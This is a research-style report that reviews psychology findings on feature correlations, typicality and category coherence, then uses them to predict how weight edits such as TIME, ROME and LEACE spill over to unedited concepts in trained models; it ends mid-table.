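To find the correlations, the psychologists had 300 students list features of 190 things, 19 from each of four categories of living things and six categories of artifacts. Applying the same cutoff as in McRae's 2005 norms left 1,242 features, of which 240 belonged to three or more things. Among those 240, they found 1,190 pairs that were correlated at the 1% significance level, about 4% of all possible pairs. Some of these are probably accidents, since roughly 1% of unrelated pairs would pass this test by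 chance. But people leave many shared features off their lists, so some real correlations must also be missing from the norms.

In living things, 11% of feature pairs were correlated, compared with 6% in artifacts. The average living thing had 33 correlated pairs and the average artifact had 14, although both had about the same number of individual features (16.5 and 15). Fruits had the most correlated pairs, averaging 41, and tools had the fewest, averaging 7. The categories didn't include flowers.

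McRae (1992), in *Correlated Properties in Artifact and Natural Kind Concepts*, used the same norms to test whether correlations affect how quickly people confirm that something has a feature. For example, people hunt both deer and ducks, but being hunted is strongly correlated with other features of deer, such as having antlers and living in the woods, and only weakly with features of ducks, such as swimming and migrating. Twenty students saw the name of a thing, then a feature, and pressed a key to say whether the thing had that feature. When the feature was strongly correlated with the thing's other features, they took 820 milliseconds on average and made errors 4.3% of the time, compared with 912 milliseconds and 13.0% when it wasn't.

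The two groups of items were matched for how many people had listed the feature, so the difference isn't just that more people think of deer as hunted. McRae suggests that reading "hunted by people" calls up the features that usually go with it. Those features fit a deer better than a duck, so it is easier to say yes for deer.

Another experiment measured priming, the effect of one word on how quickly people respond to the next. Forty-eight students saw a word for a fifth of a second and then answered a question about another word, such as whether it named something animate. They responded to "hawk" faster after "eagle" than after "sandals", and across all the word pairs they responded 47 milliseconds faster when the first word was similar to the second. McRae and colleagues then tried to predict which similar words would show the most priming. For artifacts, the number of shared features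 explained 15% of the variation, and correlated feature pairs added almost nothing. For living things, shared features explained a nonsignificant 4%, and correlated feature pairs explained 25% of the remaining variation.

The psychologists' measure also counted broken correlations. Eagles have feathers and fly, so they got a positive score for that pair of features. Ostriches have feathers but don't fly, so they got a negative score, and carrots, which have neither feature, got zero. When the psychologists left out the negative scores, the 25% fell to 9%, which was not statistically significant. A missing feature therefore seems to matter more when the features that usually accompany it are still there. But the study used only 34 pairs of living things, and the result depended on how the psychologists set up the measure, so the exact percentages don't mean much.

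### Correlations that people ignore

When people sort unfamiliar things into groups, they often pay little attention to how the features go together. In *Family Resemblance, Conceptual Cohesiveness, and Category Construction*, Medin, Wattenmaker and Hampson (1987) gave students ten cartoon animals that differed in head shape, number of legs, markings and tail length. The animals formed two families of five, each with a prototype and four other members that matched it on three of the four features. The psychologists asked the students to divide the animals into two equal groups in whatever way seemed natural, and expected many students to find the families.

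Every student sorted the animals by a single feature, putting, for example, all the four-legged animals in one group and all the eight-legged ones in the other. Giving the animals more features didn't change this, and neither did telling students to use all of them. In one version, the psychologists told 20 students that half of the animals lived on the surface of the water and half at the bottom, and pointed out the best example of each. Nineteen of the students still sorted by one feature.

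This doesn't quite show that people miss correlations, because with ten animals arranged this way, the correlation between any two features is only 0.2. In a later experiment, Medin and colleagues gave 38 students descriptions of eight imaginary diseases with five symptoms each. Within each of two pairs, the symptoms were perfectly correlated. One pair was easy to connect, such as earache and dizziness, and the other was harder, such as a sore throat and a skin rash. The students could sort the diseases by either pair or by the remaining symptom alone.

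| Basis for sorting | Diseases (38 students) | Animals (24 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Correlated features that are easy to connect | 21 | 16 |
| Correlated features that are hard to connect | 7 | 5 |
| A single feature | 4 | 2 |
| Something else | 6 | 1 |

The animal version paired features such as being brightly colored and being poisonous. In both versions, most students used correlations, and they strongly preferred the ones they could explain. Some wrote, for example, that an ear infection could cause both earache and dizziness.

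Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin had argued in 1985 that correlation alone can't explain what makes a concept coherent. They thought people's concept of a bird includes a rough theory of how its features fit together, as well as a list of those features. For example, wings and hollow bones make flying possible, and flying helps birds reach the nests in trees where they lay their eggs. The psychologist Frank Keil had raised a related problem, that the world contains a great many correlations and something has to pick out the ones that matter. The sorting experiment supports both arguments. The symptoms in each pair were perfectly correlated, so the strength of the correlation can't explain why students preferred one pair to the other.

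But the preference may instead come from experience, if students had met more people who had an earache and felt dizzy than people who had a sore throat and a rash. In that case, they may have relied on the correlation and added the explanation afterward. The experiment doesn't rule out either possibility.

An explanation can also make people notice weaker patterns. Medin and colleagues drew animals that differed in body size, feet, ears, mouth and whether they had feathers or hair, again in two families, and told 24 students that half of the animals could fly. Nine students now sorted by family and gave reasons related to flying. Fourteen still used a single feature, most often feathers or hair.

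McRae and colleagues think the two sides are studying different things. People probably use theories when they reason about an odd case, but rely on features and their correlations when they recognize a word or an object in passing. This would explain why correlations showed up in McRae's timed tasks and hardly at all in Malt and Smith's ratings, but not where the theories come from.

### One changed feature or several

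If the features of living things are more closely connected, changing one of them should cast doubt on the others. Hampton, Storms and colleagues (2009) tested this in *Feature Integration in Natural Language Concepts* with hybrids of similar species, such as crabs and lobsters or roses and dandelions. They told 375 Belgian students about a remote island contaminated by a nuclear accident. One creature, for example, looked and acted just like a crab, as did its offspring, but its eyes had a structure normally found only in lobsters. The students read about all eight combinations of appearance, insides and offspring, saw each pair of species only once, and said whether the creature or plant belonged to one of the two species.

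Another 320 students did the same for pairs of artifacts, such as churches and art galleries or ties and scarves. The artifacts varied in appearance, the function they were made for and the function they have now. The next table shows how often students said yes before and after one of these aspects switched to match the other category. The other two aspects still match the original category in the middle column and have already switched in the right-hand column.

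| Aspect that switches | Others still match | Others have switched |
|---|---|---|
| Living thing: appearance | 96% → 63% | 22% → 12% |
| Living thing: insides | 96% → 84% | 16% → 12% |
| Living thing: offspring | 96% → 51% | 30% → 12% |
| Artifact: appearance | 95% → 84% | 11% → 7% |
| Artifact: original function | 95% → 79% | 30% → 7% |
| Artifact: current function | 95% → 41% | 59% → 7% |

For living things, changing one feature mattered much more when the others were still normal. When a crab-like creature had lobster-like offspring, the share of students who called it a crab fell by 45 points if it was otherwise normal, but by only 18 points if it already looked like a lobster and had a lobster's insides. For artifacts, the effect of losing the current function hardly depended on the other features. It lowered the share by 54 points when they were normal and by 52 when they had already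 changed. Percentages near 0 have little room to fall, but the difference between living things and artifacts remained when Hampton and colleagues converted the percentages to a scale that allows for this. Appearance was the only artifact feature that mattered more when the others were intact.

The psychologists describe the features of artifacts as additive, since each contributes a roughly fixed amount, and the features of living things as interactive. This difference also affected how people classified hybrids. Half the students judged whether a given creature was a crab, and the other half judged whether it was a lobster. If every hybrid had to be one or the other, the two percentages would add up to 100. They added up to 85 for living things whose appearance conflicted with their insides and offspring, and to 81 for those whose offspring conflicted with their appearance and insides,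 so people often thought the hybrid was neither. For artifacts the totals were between 95 and 109, and a few objects apparently counted as both.

Hampton and colleagues suggest that people believe a hidden cause, such as genes, produces a living thing's appearance, insides and offspring. In their view, the first feature out of place makes people doubt that the cause is present, so further mismatches have less confidence left to reduce. The researchers didn't test this explanation directly. Appearance also combined several features, since a plant that looks just like a rose has a rose's petals, leaves and thorns. An unusual color alone would presumably make people doubt much less that a plant is a rose.

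### What a network learns from correlations alone

A simple neural network learns only from examples of which features go with which things, without any theory or first-hand experience of them. In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) worked out exactly what such a network learns and in what order.

Their network takes in the identity of an item, such as a canary, and predicts its features. A weight matrix W¹ maps the input x to a hidden layer, and a second matrix W² maps that layer to the output, so the prediction is ŷ = W²W¹x. After each example, training adjusts both matrices slightly to reduce the squared difference between the predicted features and the real ones. Unlike models used in practice, the network is linear, meaning it only multiplies and adds, which makes the mathematics solvable.

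One of their examples has four items: a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. Suppose that all four grow, the two animals move and the two plants have roots. Each item also has a feature of its own: the canary flies, the salmon swims, the oak has bark and the rose has petals. A method called singular value decomposition splits this table of items and features into "modes". A mode consists of a pattern v across the items, a pattern u across the features and a strength s, the singular value. Multiplying the three together for each mode and adding up the results gives back the original table:

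Table = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + s₃u₃v₃ᵀ + s₄u₄v₄ᵀ

| Mode | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All living things | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | √7 ≈ 2.65 |
| Animals or plants | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | √3 ≈ 1.73 |
| Canary or salmon | 0.71 | −0.71 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Oak or rose | 0 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 | 1 |

The strength of the animal–plant mode, for example, is calculated from each feature's total across the items, weighted by the numbers in that row. Moving gets 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 and roots get −1. Flying and swimming get 0.5 each, bark and petals get −0.5 each, and growing gets 0 because it doesn't distinguish animals from plants. The squares of these totals add up to 3, and the strength is the square root of that sum, √3. Broad distinctions have larger strengths because more features vary with them.

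Strength determines when the network learns a mode. If its weights start out small and random, its version of a mode has a strength a that begins near zero and grows at a rate of 2a(s − a)/τ, where τ is a constant that sets the speed of learning. Growth is slow while a is tiny, speeds up as a increases, and stops when a reaches s. If a starts at a small value ε, the time this takes is about

t = (τ/s) × ln(s/ε)

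With ε = 0.001, the network learns what all living things have in common by about 3.0τ and the difference between animals and plants by 4.3τ. It needs 6.9τ to tell a canary from a salmon or an oak from a rose. Saxe and colleagues compare this with children, who generally learn broad distinctions before fine ones.

The order of learning leads to a strange temporary mistake. The network's prediction for a feature is the sum of what the modes contribute. If it finished learning each mode before starting on the next, its predictions for the salmon would change like this:

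| Feature of the salmon | All living things | + animals or plants | + canary or salmon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Moves | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Has roots | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Swims | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Flies | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |

Halfway through training, the network partly predicts that salmon fly, although none of its examples included a flying salmon. It has learned that salmon are animals and that one of its two animals flies, but not yet how the two differ. It starts learning that difference before it has fully learned what the animals share, so the prediction never reaches 0.5. With ε = 0.001, it peaks at about 0.38 and then falls to zero. Saxe and colleagues liken this to children who believe that worms have bones, though they can't have seen a worm with bones.

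A network with a single matrix of weights doesn't make this mistake. It learns all the modes at nearly the same time, so their contributions to the prediction that a salmon can fly cancel out from the start. The mistake therefore comes from both the hidden layer and the correlations.

Even after training, the network's prediction that a canary can fly is spread across three modes. The mode for all living things contributes 1/4, the animal–plant mode 1/4 and the canary–salmon mode 1/2, for a total of 1. The first two modes contribute the same amounts for the salmon, and the network correctly predicts that it can't fly only because the canary–salmon mode subtracts 1/2. The two animals are bound together in the sense that the network's knowledge of each consists largely of numbers it also uses for the other.

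A feature that doesn't go along with others is much harder to build a category on. Saxe and colleagues calculated when a network can pick out a hidden category from a large, noisy set of items and features. It can do so only if this quantity, which they call coherence, is greater than 1:

C = (p − q)² / (q(1 − q)) × KₒK_f / √(NₒN_f)

Here Nₒ and N_f are the total numbers of items and features, Kₒ and K_f are the numbers in the category, p is the probability that a member has one of the category's features, and q is the probability that a feature appears elsewhere. Take 1,000 items and 1,600 features, with p = 0.6 and q = 0.2. A category of 40 items that share 40 features has a coherence of 1.26, so the network can learn it. If the 40 items shared only one feature, the coherence would be 0.03. This fits the common-sense view that dogs are a better category than blue things.

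These results come from a very simple network and tidy data, which almost certainly affect the exact numbers. But a more complicated, nonlinear network in earlier work also separated animals from plants first, then birds from fish, and finally individual species, so the order doesn't depend on the simplifications.

### A duck with four legs

If the canary–salmon mode disappeared from the trained network, its predictions for the two animals would become identical. The network would still predict that the canary grows and moves, but its prediction for flying would fall from 1 to 0.5, and its prediction for swimming, a feature of the salmon, would rise from 0 to 0.5.

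People with semantic dementia make errors of this kind. In this disease, damage to the brain's temporal lobes gradually destroys knowledge of what words mean and what objects are. Sasha Bozeat and colleagues studied patients' drawings in *A duck with four legs* (2003). The patients tended to lose an object's distinctive features before those it shares with many others, and they sometimes added features typical of related objects. For example, the duck in the title has four legs, like dogs, horses and most other animals that people commonly draw.

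The comparison with the network is loose. The mathematics doesn't imply that damage must remove the weakest modes first, and a disease that destroys brain tissue over years is very different from a change to one fact. We also can't tell from a drawing why the extra legs appeared. The patient may have forgotten something specific to ducks and fallen back on what most animals have, or may have drawn four legs out of habit.

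## What do these findings predict about editing a trained model?

Nearly all the findings on typicality, centrality and correlation come from studies of people, and the psychologists who reported them weren't writing about model editing. Applying the findings to trained models is this report's inference. It could be wrong even if every finding about people is right, because it assumes that models have learned roughly the same typical features, similarities and correlations as people. Researchers have tested parts of this assumption, with mixed results.

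### Do models share people's sense of what is typical?

Early language models were poor at predicting which members of a category people find typical. Gupta, Haarer and colleagues review the earlier results in *Cross-Language Typicality Effects in a Multilingual Large Language Model* (2025). Rankings from Word2vec, a 2013 method for turning words into vectors, correlated only 0.29 with people's. *Do language models learn typicality judgments from text?* (Misra, Ettinger and Rayz, 2021) reports correlations of up to 0.40 for models such as GPT-2, and *How Well Do Deep Learning Models Capture Human Concepts?* (Vemuri, Shah and Varma, 2024) finds several models above 0.40. Gupta's team asked GPT-4o-mini to rate how typical each item was, from 1 to 10. Its ratings correlated 0.69 with American norms and 0.74 with French ones, but only 0.17 with Portuguese ones. The Portuguese norms came from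 children, which may explain part of the gap.

A model's answers to a questionnaire may not reflect how it stores concepts, though, and an edit changes what is stored. Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, measured how closely the vector for an item such as "robin" aligned with the vector for its category, "bird", in more than 40 open models. The item vectors fell into groups much like human categories, but within a category, an item's closeness to the category vector had little to do with its typicality. Most correlations with people's typicality ratings were below 0.2, although BERT, an older and much smaller model, reached 0.38.

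These results count against the inference, but the vector for a single word may be a poor guide to a model's concept. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, gave Llama 3 70B a description of a thing and recorded the vector from which the model would produce its name. Predictions based on these vectors had a median correlation of 0.82 with people's ratings across 52 combinations of category and feature, such as the speed of animals. The vectors differed most from people's judgments on color, followed by texture and shape, so a model trained only on text may be poorly suited to testing predictions about red roses.

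Newer models seem closer to people. *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026) reports that GPT-4 and three later models organized words in a more human-like way than GPT-3.5 did, but model size explained only 16% of the variation. In *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?*, Abassy, Feng and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models questions such as how likely a duck is to lay eggs (category validity) and how likely a bird that lays eggs is to be a duck (cue validity). Averaged over groups of models, the answers correlated with people's at 0.79 to 0.87 for category validity and 0.73 to 0.75 for cue validity.

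There is less evidence on image models. *From Pixels to Human Typicality Judgments* (Inbar and Golan, 2025) reanalyzed an experiment in which people saw five pictures of the same kind of thing and picked the most and least typical. The best of 15 models that recognize pictures but don't generate them predicted both choices 15.3% of the time. Guessing would be right 5% of the time, and people disagree so much that the most one could expect is about 33%.

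Models may also exaggerate what is typical, which could make typical features harder to remove from them than the human experiments suggest. *The One-Word Census* (2026) asked 105 language models to name one member of a category and compared their answers with the first ones people gave when listing as many members as they could. The comparison is rough because the tasks differed. Across 14 categories, the most common answer made up 75% of the models' answers, compared with 34% of people's first answers. For fruit, 14% of people said "orange" first, but only 3 of 828 model answers were "orange". Image generators show a similar pattern for abstract words. In *Instantiation of Human Values in Image Generation* (2026), 63% of the pictures of "success" showed a man in a suit at an office desk, while people also associated success with exams and athletic training.

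The match between models and people is close enough to make predictions worth testing, but not close enough to take their success for granted.

### Six predictions

| Prediction | Example edit | Measurement | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Spillover falls with distance from the edited concept | Make roses blue | How much bluer tulips, oaks and trucks become | Trucks change as much as tulips |
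| 2. A feature that many neighbors share is harder to change in one concept than a distinctive one | Remove zebras' manes or their stripes | Share of zebras without the feature by the time 5% of horses and donkeys have changed | Manes are as easy to remove as stripes |
| 3. Features correlated with the edited one move with it | Remove ducks' feathers | Change in each other feature of ducks, compared with its correlation with feathers | Beaks change no more than features unrelated to feathers |
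| 4. Where correlation and dependency part, side effects follow correlation | Remove the buttons from jackets | Share of jackets that lose their sleeves | Sleeves stay, and only the fastening changes |
| 5. Of two equally typical features, the more central one costs more to remove | Straighten boomerangs or bananas | Share of the thing's other features that change once 90% are straight | Bananas change as much as boomerangs |
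| 6. Concepts in crowded regions suffer more than isolated ones | Make horses green | Change in two animals equally similar to horses, one with many close neighbors and one with few | Both animals change equally |

Each edit needs a fresh copy of the model and a comparison with the unedited one. When a test compares two edits, the two edits should be equally effective, because an edit that barely works will probably have few side effects.

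A test of whether research on human concepts predicts how edits affect a model should measure similarity by people's judgments. If spillover follows distances between the model's own vectors but not those judgments, then similarity does affect spillover, but research on human concepts is a poor guide to the model.

### Distance and crowding

Roger Shepard proposed in 1987 that when people or animals learn something about one thing, they apply it less to other things the more those differ from the first. The drop is steep at first and then levels off. Carstensen and Favila (2025) found this kind of curve when they compared distances between vectors in 26 image-recognition models with people's similarity judgments.

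Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024), in *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, tested when four language models extend a new property from one category to other things. They told a model that birds, for example, are "daxable", a made-up word, and asked whether something else was daxable too. The models mostly answered yes for members of the category and no for other things. The probability of a yes also correlated, at between 0.59 and 0.68, with a measure of similarity based on people's judgments, by which a bee is more like a bird than a penguin is.

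The models in that study read about the property in a prompt, so their weights didn't change. The four-item network of Saxe and colleagues, which learns about a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose, shows how a weight edit could spread in the same way. Each item has a vector h in the hidden layer, and its entry for each mode is √s × v, where s is the mode's strength and v is the item's value in that mode. Saxe's team didn't edit the network, but their equations show what would happen. Suppose an editor adds the feature "blue" to the rose by making the smallest possible change to the second weight matrix. The change in any item j is then

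(hⱼ · h_rose) / (h_rose · h_rose)

This is 1 for the rose, 0.37 for the oak and 0.14 for the canary and the salmon, so the other plant turns bluer than the animals do. In such a small network, an editor could avoid this by requiring the other three items to stay the same. That is harder in a large model, which stores far more features than it has dimensions and so can't keep them fully separate.

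A concept with many close neighbors is more likely to be near whatever someone edits, so crowding matters partly because of distance. The sixth prediction is that crowding also matters when distance is equal. If a deer and a camel are equally similar to a horse, the deer will change more when horses are edited to be green, because elk, moose and antelope are already so close to it that a small shift could blur the differences. The evidence in people is that students found Rosch and Mervis's letter strings harder to learn when the strings overlapped more with another category.

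Language models also show a hint of this. The psychologist John Anderson discovered that people take longer to recall a fact about something when they have learned many other facts about it, which is called the fan effect. *Large Language Model Recall Uncertainty is Modulated by the Fan Effect* (Roberts, Moore and colleagues, 2024) reports that language models are likewise less certain when there are more competing associations, whether those come from the prompt or from training. But uncertain recall isn't the same as vulnerability to an edit, so this prediction has weaker support than the one about distance.

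### Shared and distinctive features

Removing a shared feature from one concept may also remove it from neighboring concepts that should keep it. In the four-item network, the smallest edit to the second weight matrix that stops the network from predicting that the canary moves also reduces, from 1 to 0.63, the salmon's score for moving. The same kind of edit for the canary's flying lowers the salmon's flying score from 0 to −0.37, which does no harm because salmon don't fly.

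The edit and its spillover are equally large in both cases, but the neighbor has the feature in only one of them. The test in the table therefore measures how many zebras can lose the feature while damage to horses and donkeys stays within a set limit. Counting how many horses lose their stripes would make stripes look easy to remove however poorly the edit worked, because horses have none.

The test also needs a reliable list of shared features, and the fuller norms by Suresh and colleagues are a better source than people's own lists.

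### Correlation and dependency

Some of the best evidence that correlated features move together in models comes from steering, which temporarily changes a model's internal vectors without changing its weights. In *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) estimated a direction in Llama models for each of 32 scales, such as beautiful–ugly and soft–hard, by averaging the differences between the vectors for ten pairs of opposites. The angles between the directions closely matched the correlations between the same scales in a survey of 1,750 Americans who rated 360 words.

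The researchers then pushed a word's vector w along one of these directions:

w′ = w + α‖w‖f

Here f is the direction, with length 1, ‖w‖ is the length of w, and α is the size of the push, set to 0.33. If another direction has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with f, the word also moves along that direction, half as far. Pushing "piano" toward beautiful therefore also moves it toward soft if the two directions are aligned. The models' answers changed accordingly, with larger side effects on scales whose directions were closer to f. Both the side effects and the intended effect were much smaller in the larger model. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline, 2025) had reported the same pattern for the vectors that models assign to words before any further processing.

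If weight edits work similarly, removing feathers from a model's concept of a duck should make the concept more likely to lose its beak as well. The concept might also gain fur, since things with feathers rarely have fur. This is a big extrapolation, though, because scales like beautiful–ugly are much broader than features like beaks.

These results don't show what happens when a feature is correlated with others that don't depend on it. For example, Sloman and colleagues, citing Malt and Smith's 1984 study, note that buttons on clothing are correlated with zippers and sleeves, so learning that a garment has buttons tells people quite a lot about it. Yet buttons are highly mutable, because little about clothing depends on them. People can easily imagine a jacket that closes with snaps and still has both sleeves. A model that has learned only which features occur together has no obvious way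 to distinguish correlation from dependence, so removing the buttons could also remove the sleeves from some jackets.

Sleeves make a clearer test than zippers. Shirts, jackets and trousers are more likely than socks to have buttons and zippers, but an individual jacket often has one instead of the other. Removing the buttons could therefore make zippers rarer or more common, depending on which pattern the model has learned.

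There is already some reason to doubt this prediction for newer language models. In *Failures and Successes to Learn a Core Conceptual Distinction*, Hu, van Paridon and Lupyan (2026) asked people to rate statements from −3 (completely false) to 3 (completely true). "Airplanes have wings" was rated 2.9, and the rating fell only to 2.6 when the statement was that airplanes have wings because they are airplanes. The same change lowered the rating for having passengers from 1.8 to 0.6. In six older models, including BERT and GPT-2, the vectors for things were closer to features like wings than to features like passengers, but this difference largely disappeared once the researchers accounted for how common the features were. GPT-4's ratings still showed a clear difference.

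Abassy and colleagues found something similar in more recent models. Most of the larger ones rejected "Canadians are right-handed", as people do, although most Canadians are right-handed. So models can learn more than which features are common. But a feature that airplanes have because they are airplanes isn't quite the same as a feature that other features depend on. A model that answers such questions well might still store buttons and sleeves in a way that makes them change together.

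The predictions about centrality and buttons are probably compatible. Even if side effects follow correlation, removing a central feature should cause more of them, because central features are usually also correlated with whatever depends on them. Few things fly without wings, for example, so a model could treat wings as important without having learned that flight depends on them. Bananas and boomerangs are a useful comparison because Medin and Shoben's students thought that practically none of either are straight. But the two also differ in other ways, such as how often they appear in photographs, so a proper test would need many such pairs. If removing central features still causes more side effects when the pairs are matched for correlation as well as typicality, the model has probably learned something about dependencies, which would be evidence against the prediction that side effects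 follow correlation.

### Which theories the predictions separate

Finding that spillover falls with distance wouldn't favor prototype theory over exemplar theory, because both predict it. If a model compares new things with stored examples, changing the rose examples should affect similar flowers most. Exemplar theory can explain crowding too, because similar examples from other categories compete. The two theories are hard to tell apart even without editing. Xu and colleagues could sort things into categories about equally well with either one. Inbar and Golan found that neither consistently did better, although their simulations suggest that better-designed experiments could show which one does.

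The prediction about correlated features is more useful here. If a prototype is only a list of separately weighted attributes, an editor could delete a duck's feathers and keep its beak. Exemplar theory fits better with the two changing together, because stored examples of ducks have both. A prototype theory that includes correlations could also explain this.

The jacket test distinguishes accounts based on correlation from accounts based on dependency. The centrality test does too if the features are matched for correlation.

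If a model stored each fact in a separate place, none of the six predictions would follow. An edit to roses could leave tulips and trucks equally unaffected, and any accidental damage to other concepts would not depend on how similar they are to roses.

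## Why does a change to a model's weights reach concepts that were not edited?

Stable Diffusion uses the same weight matrices to turn the vectors for "roses", "poppies" and "truck" into keys and values, so changing them to edit "roses" also changes the output for other words. For simple edits, a few lines of algebra give the size of that change.

### Making roses blue

TIME starts from two prompts, "a pack of roses" and "a pack of blue roses". Orgad and colleagues take the vector for "roses" from each of them, here called c and c*. They discard the vector for "blue", but the text encoder has already mixed some blue into c*. The existing matrix W turns c into Wc, which leads to red roses, and c* into k* = Wc*, which leads to blue ones. The edit replaces W with the matrix W′ that minimizes

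‖W′c − k*‖² + λ‖W′ − W‖²

The first term is small when plain "roses" gives nearly the same output as "blue roses" used to. The second is small when the matrix has hardly changed, and λ sets how much that matters. The full version adds up the first term over all the words in the prompt, but one word is enough to show what happens. The minimum is at

W′ = (λW + k*cᵀ)(λI + ccᵀ)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix. The first bracket equals W(λI + ccᵀ) + (k* − Wc)cᵀ, so W′ is W plus a correction. And because cᵀ(λI + ccᵀ) = (λ + |c|²)cᵀ, the correction simplifies to

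W′ − W = (k* − Wc)cᵀ / (λ + |c|²)

Now take the vector n of a word that nobody meant to edit, such as "poppies". Its output shifts by

(k* − Wc) × (c · n) / (λ + |c|²)

The first factor is the gap between the outputs for red and blue roses. It's the same for every n, so all words move along the same line, and the dot product c · n determines how far. Orgad and colleagues set λ to 0.1. If all the vectors have length 1, the dot product is the cosine of the angle between them, and the shifts are:

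| Cosine with "roses" | Share of the gap |
|---|---|
| 1 (roses) | 91% |
| 0.8 | 73% |
| 0.5 | 45% |
| 0.2 | 18% |
| 0 | 0% |

This is the same pattern as in Saxe's four-item network, where the oak turned bluer than the canary, except that λ was zero there. It supports the prediction that spillover falls with distance, as long as the model's cosines roughly match people's sense of similarity. Orgad's team found a similar pattern when they edited professions. An edit that made software developers female more often also made CEOs female more often, and professions with the same stereotypical gender affected one another most.

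Similarity between vectors causes both the carry-over that editors want and the spillover they don't. If an editor changes a model's weights so that its output describes dogs as green, it also describes puppies as green because the vector for "puppy" resembles the vector for "dog". If the vector for "wolf" is equally close to the one for "dog", the output for wolves changes by the same amount. The calculation doesn't include the fact that a puppy is a dog and a wolf isn't.

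Raising λ shrinks both shifts by the same factor, so the poppy's shift divided by the rose's is always c · n / |c|². A higher λ can still keep the poppy red if pictures change color at a threshold. Suppose a flower turns blue once its output has moved 60% of the way. With λ = 0.1, a rose (91%) and a poppy with a cosine of 0.8 (73%) both turn blue. With λ = 0.5, the rose moves 67% and the poppy 53%, so only the rose turns blue. But a rose in an unusual prompt, whose vector is a little further from c, might now stay red as well. Orgad and colleagues show this trade-off with an edit that puts cows on a beach. As λ rises, goats stop appearing on the beach, but cows in paintings do too.

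Including the neighbor in the calculation works better. An editor can add a term that keeps the output of W′ for "poppies" close to what it was before. With a cosine of 0.8 between roses and poppies and λ = 0.1, the poppy's shift then drops from 73% to 14%, while the rose's drops only from 91% to 81%. But a tulip with a cosine of 0.8 to roses and 0.7 to poppies would still move 56% of the way, so the editor has to include tulips in the calculation too.

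### What ROME does differently

Meng and colleagues call their method for language models ROME, short for Rank-One Model Editing. "Rank-one" means that the change to the matrix is one column of numbers multiplied by one row, which is also true of TIME's edit when it involves a single word. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME needs the landmark's key k and a new value v. It then sets

Ŵ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

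so that the value for any other key q shifts by

(v − Wk) × (kᵀC⁻¹q) / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

Unlike TIME, ROME has no λ, so the output for the Space Needle moves all the way to its target. ROME also adds a matrix C, which records how large each entry of a key tends to be and which entries tend to be large together. Meng and colleagues estimate C from a sample of Wikipedia text. ROME in effect divides by C, so an entry that is large for almost every input counts for little when ROME compares two keys.

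Imagine keys with only four entries. The first is large for nearly all subjects, the second stands for being in Seattle, and the other two stand for details of particular landmarks. Suppose that the first entry has an average square of 4 across all text, the others have 0.25, and products of different entries average out to zero. (All these numbers are invented.)

| Subject | Key | Shift without C | Shift with C |
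|---|---|---|---|
| Space Needle | (2, 1, 1, 0) | 100% | 100% |
| Another Seattle landmark | (2, 1, 0, 1) | 83% | 56% |
| A landmark elsewhere | (2, 0, 0, 1) | 67% | 11% |

Without C, even a landmark on another continent moves two-thirds of the way, because its key has the same large first entry. With C, most of that spillover disappears, but the other Seattle landmark still moves more than halfway. If Seattle appeared even less often in the text, so that the second entry had an average square of 0.05, that landmark would move 84% of the way, slightly more than without C. The correction therefore greatly reduces spillover to subjects that share only common properties with the Space Needle, but helps much less with close neighbors. This may partly explain why editing methods look so much better on randomly chosen facts than on neighboring ones.

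Neither formula gives much support to the prediction that concepts in crowded regions are damaged more. In TIME's formula, the shift of "deer" depends on its cosine with "horse", not on how many similar animals, such as elk and moose, are nearby. ROME's might even protect crowded regions slightly, because it treats a direction shared by many frequently mentioned animals as common. Crowding could still matter after the shift, if a change that is harmless for an isolated animal is enough to make the model confuse deer with elk.

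Meng's team get k by averaging the Space Needle's keys over 50 random openings of 2 to 10 tokens. The choice of v affects the landmark's other properties. They search for a v that makes "Paris" the likely answer while keeping the model's continuations of "The Space Needle is a" close to what they were. They add the second condition to prevent "essence drift", their term for the landmark ceasing to be a tower. This condition doesn't protect the landmark's height or architect in the same way. ROME replaces the whole value, which may carry other facts besides the city.

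TIME has the same weakness because the gap k* − Wc contains every difference between "roses" in the two prompts. If captions that mention blue roses are more often about dyed flowers or fantasy art, the gap probably includes some of those associations. The side effects of each edit therefore depend on both the gap, which determines which properties change, and the overlap between vectors, which determines which concepts they change in.

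### Removing a feature altogether

An editor who deletes a feature also has to decide what to do about other features correlated with it. Suppose a model stores two features, y and z, as separate numbers, each with a variance of 1, and the correlation between them is r = 0.6. Deleting only the number for z leaves y intact, and y still predicts 0.6² = 36% of the variance in z.

Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, worked out how to remove the rest with the smallest possible change. Their standard is that no linear classifier, which multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results, can predict the feature better than by always giving the same answer. They proved that this holds exactly when things with the feature and things without it have the same average vector. This is because a linear classifier can't do better than it would if every item sat at its group's average, and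 equal averages would then make the groups indistinguishable. Equal averages are equivalent to zero covariance between the feature and every number in the vector.

LEACE first "whitens" the vectors, which means transforming them so that they vary equally in all directions. It then finds the part that is correlated with the feature, converts that part back to the original scale and subtracts it. For a feature that a thing either has or lacks, this removes at most one direction in the whitened space, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out. If x is a vector measured from the average, Σ is the covariance matrix of the vectors and s is their covariance with the feature, then for a single feature the formula comes to

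x − s × (sᵀΣ⁻¹x) / (sᵀΣ⁻¹s)

The fraction is the same as in ROME, with s in place of k and Σ in place of C. In the example with y and z, the formula turns z into 0 and y into y − 0.6z. The new y has no correlation with the original z, but removing every linear trace of z also reduces y's variance from 1 to 0.64. This 36% reduction equals the amount that was recoverable before.

The table of eight animals, in which feathers and beaks had a correlation of 0.77, gives a stranger result. Erasing feathers from it changes the scores for beaks like this:

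| Animals | Beak before | Beak after |
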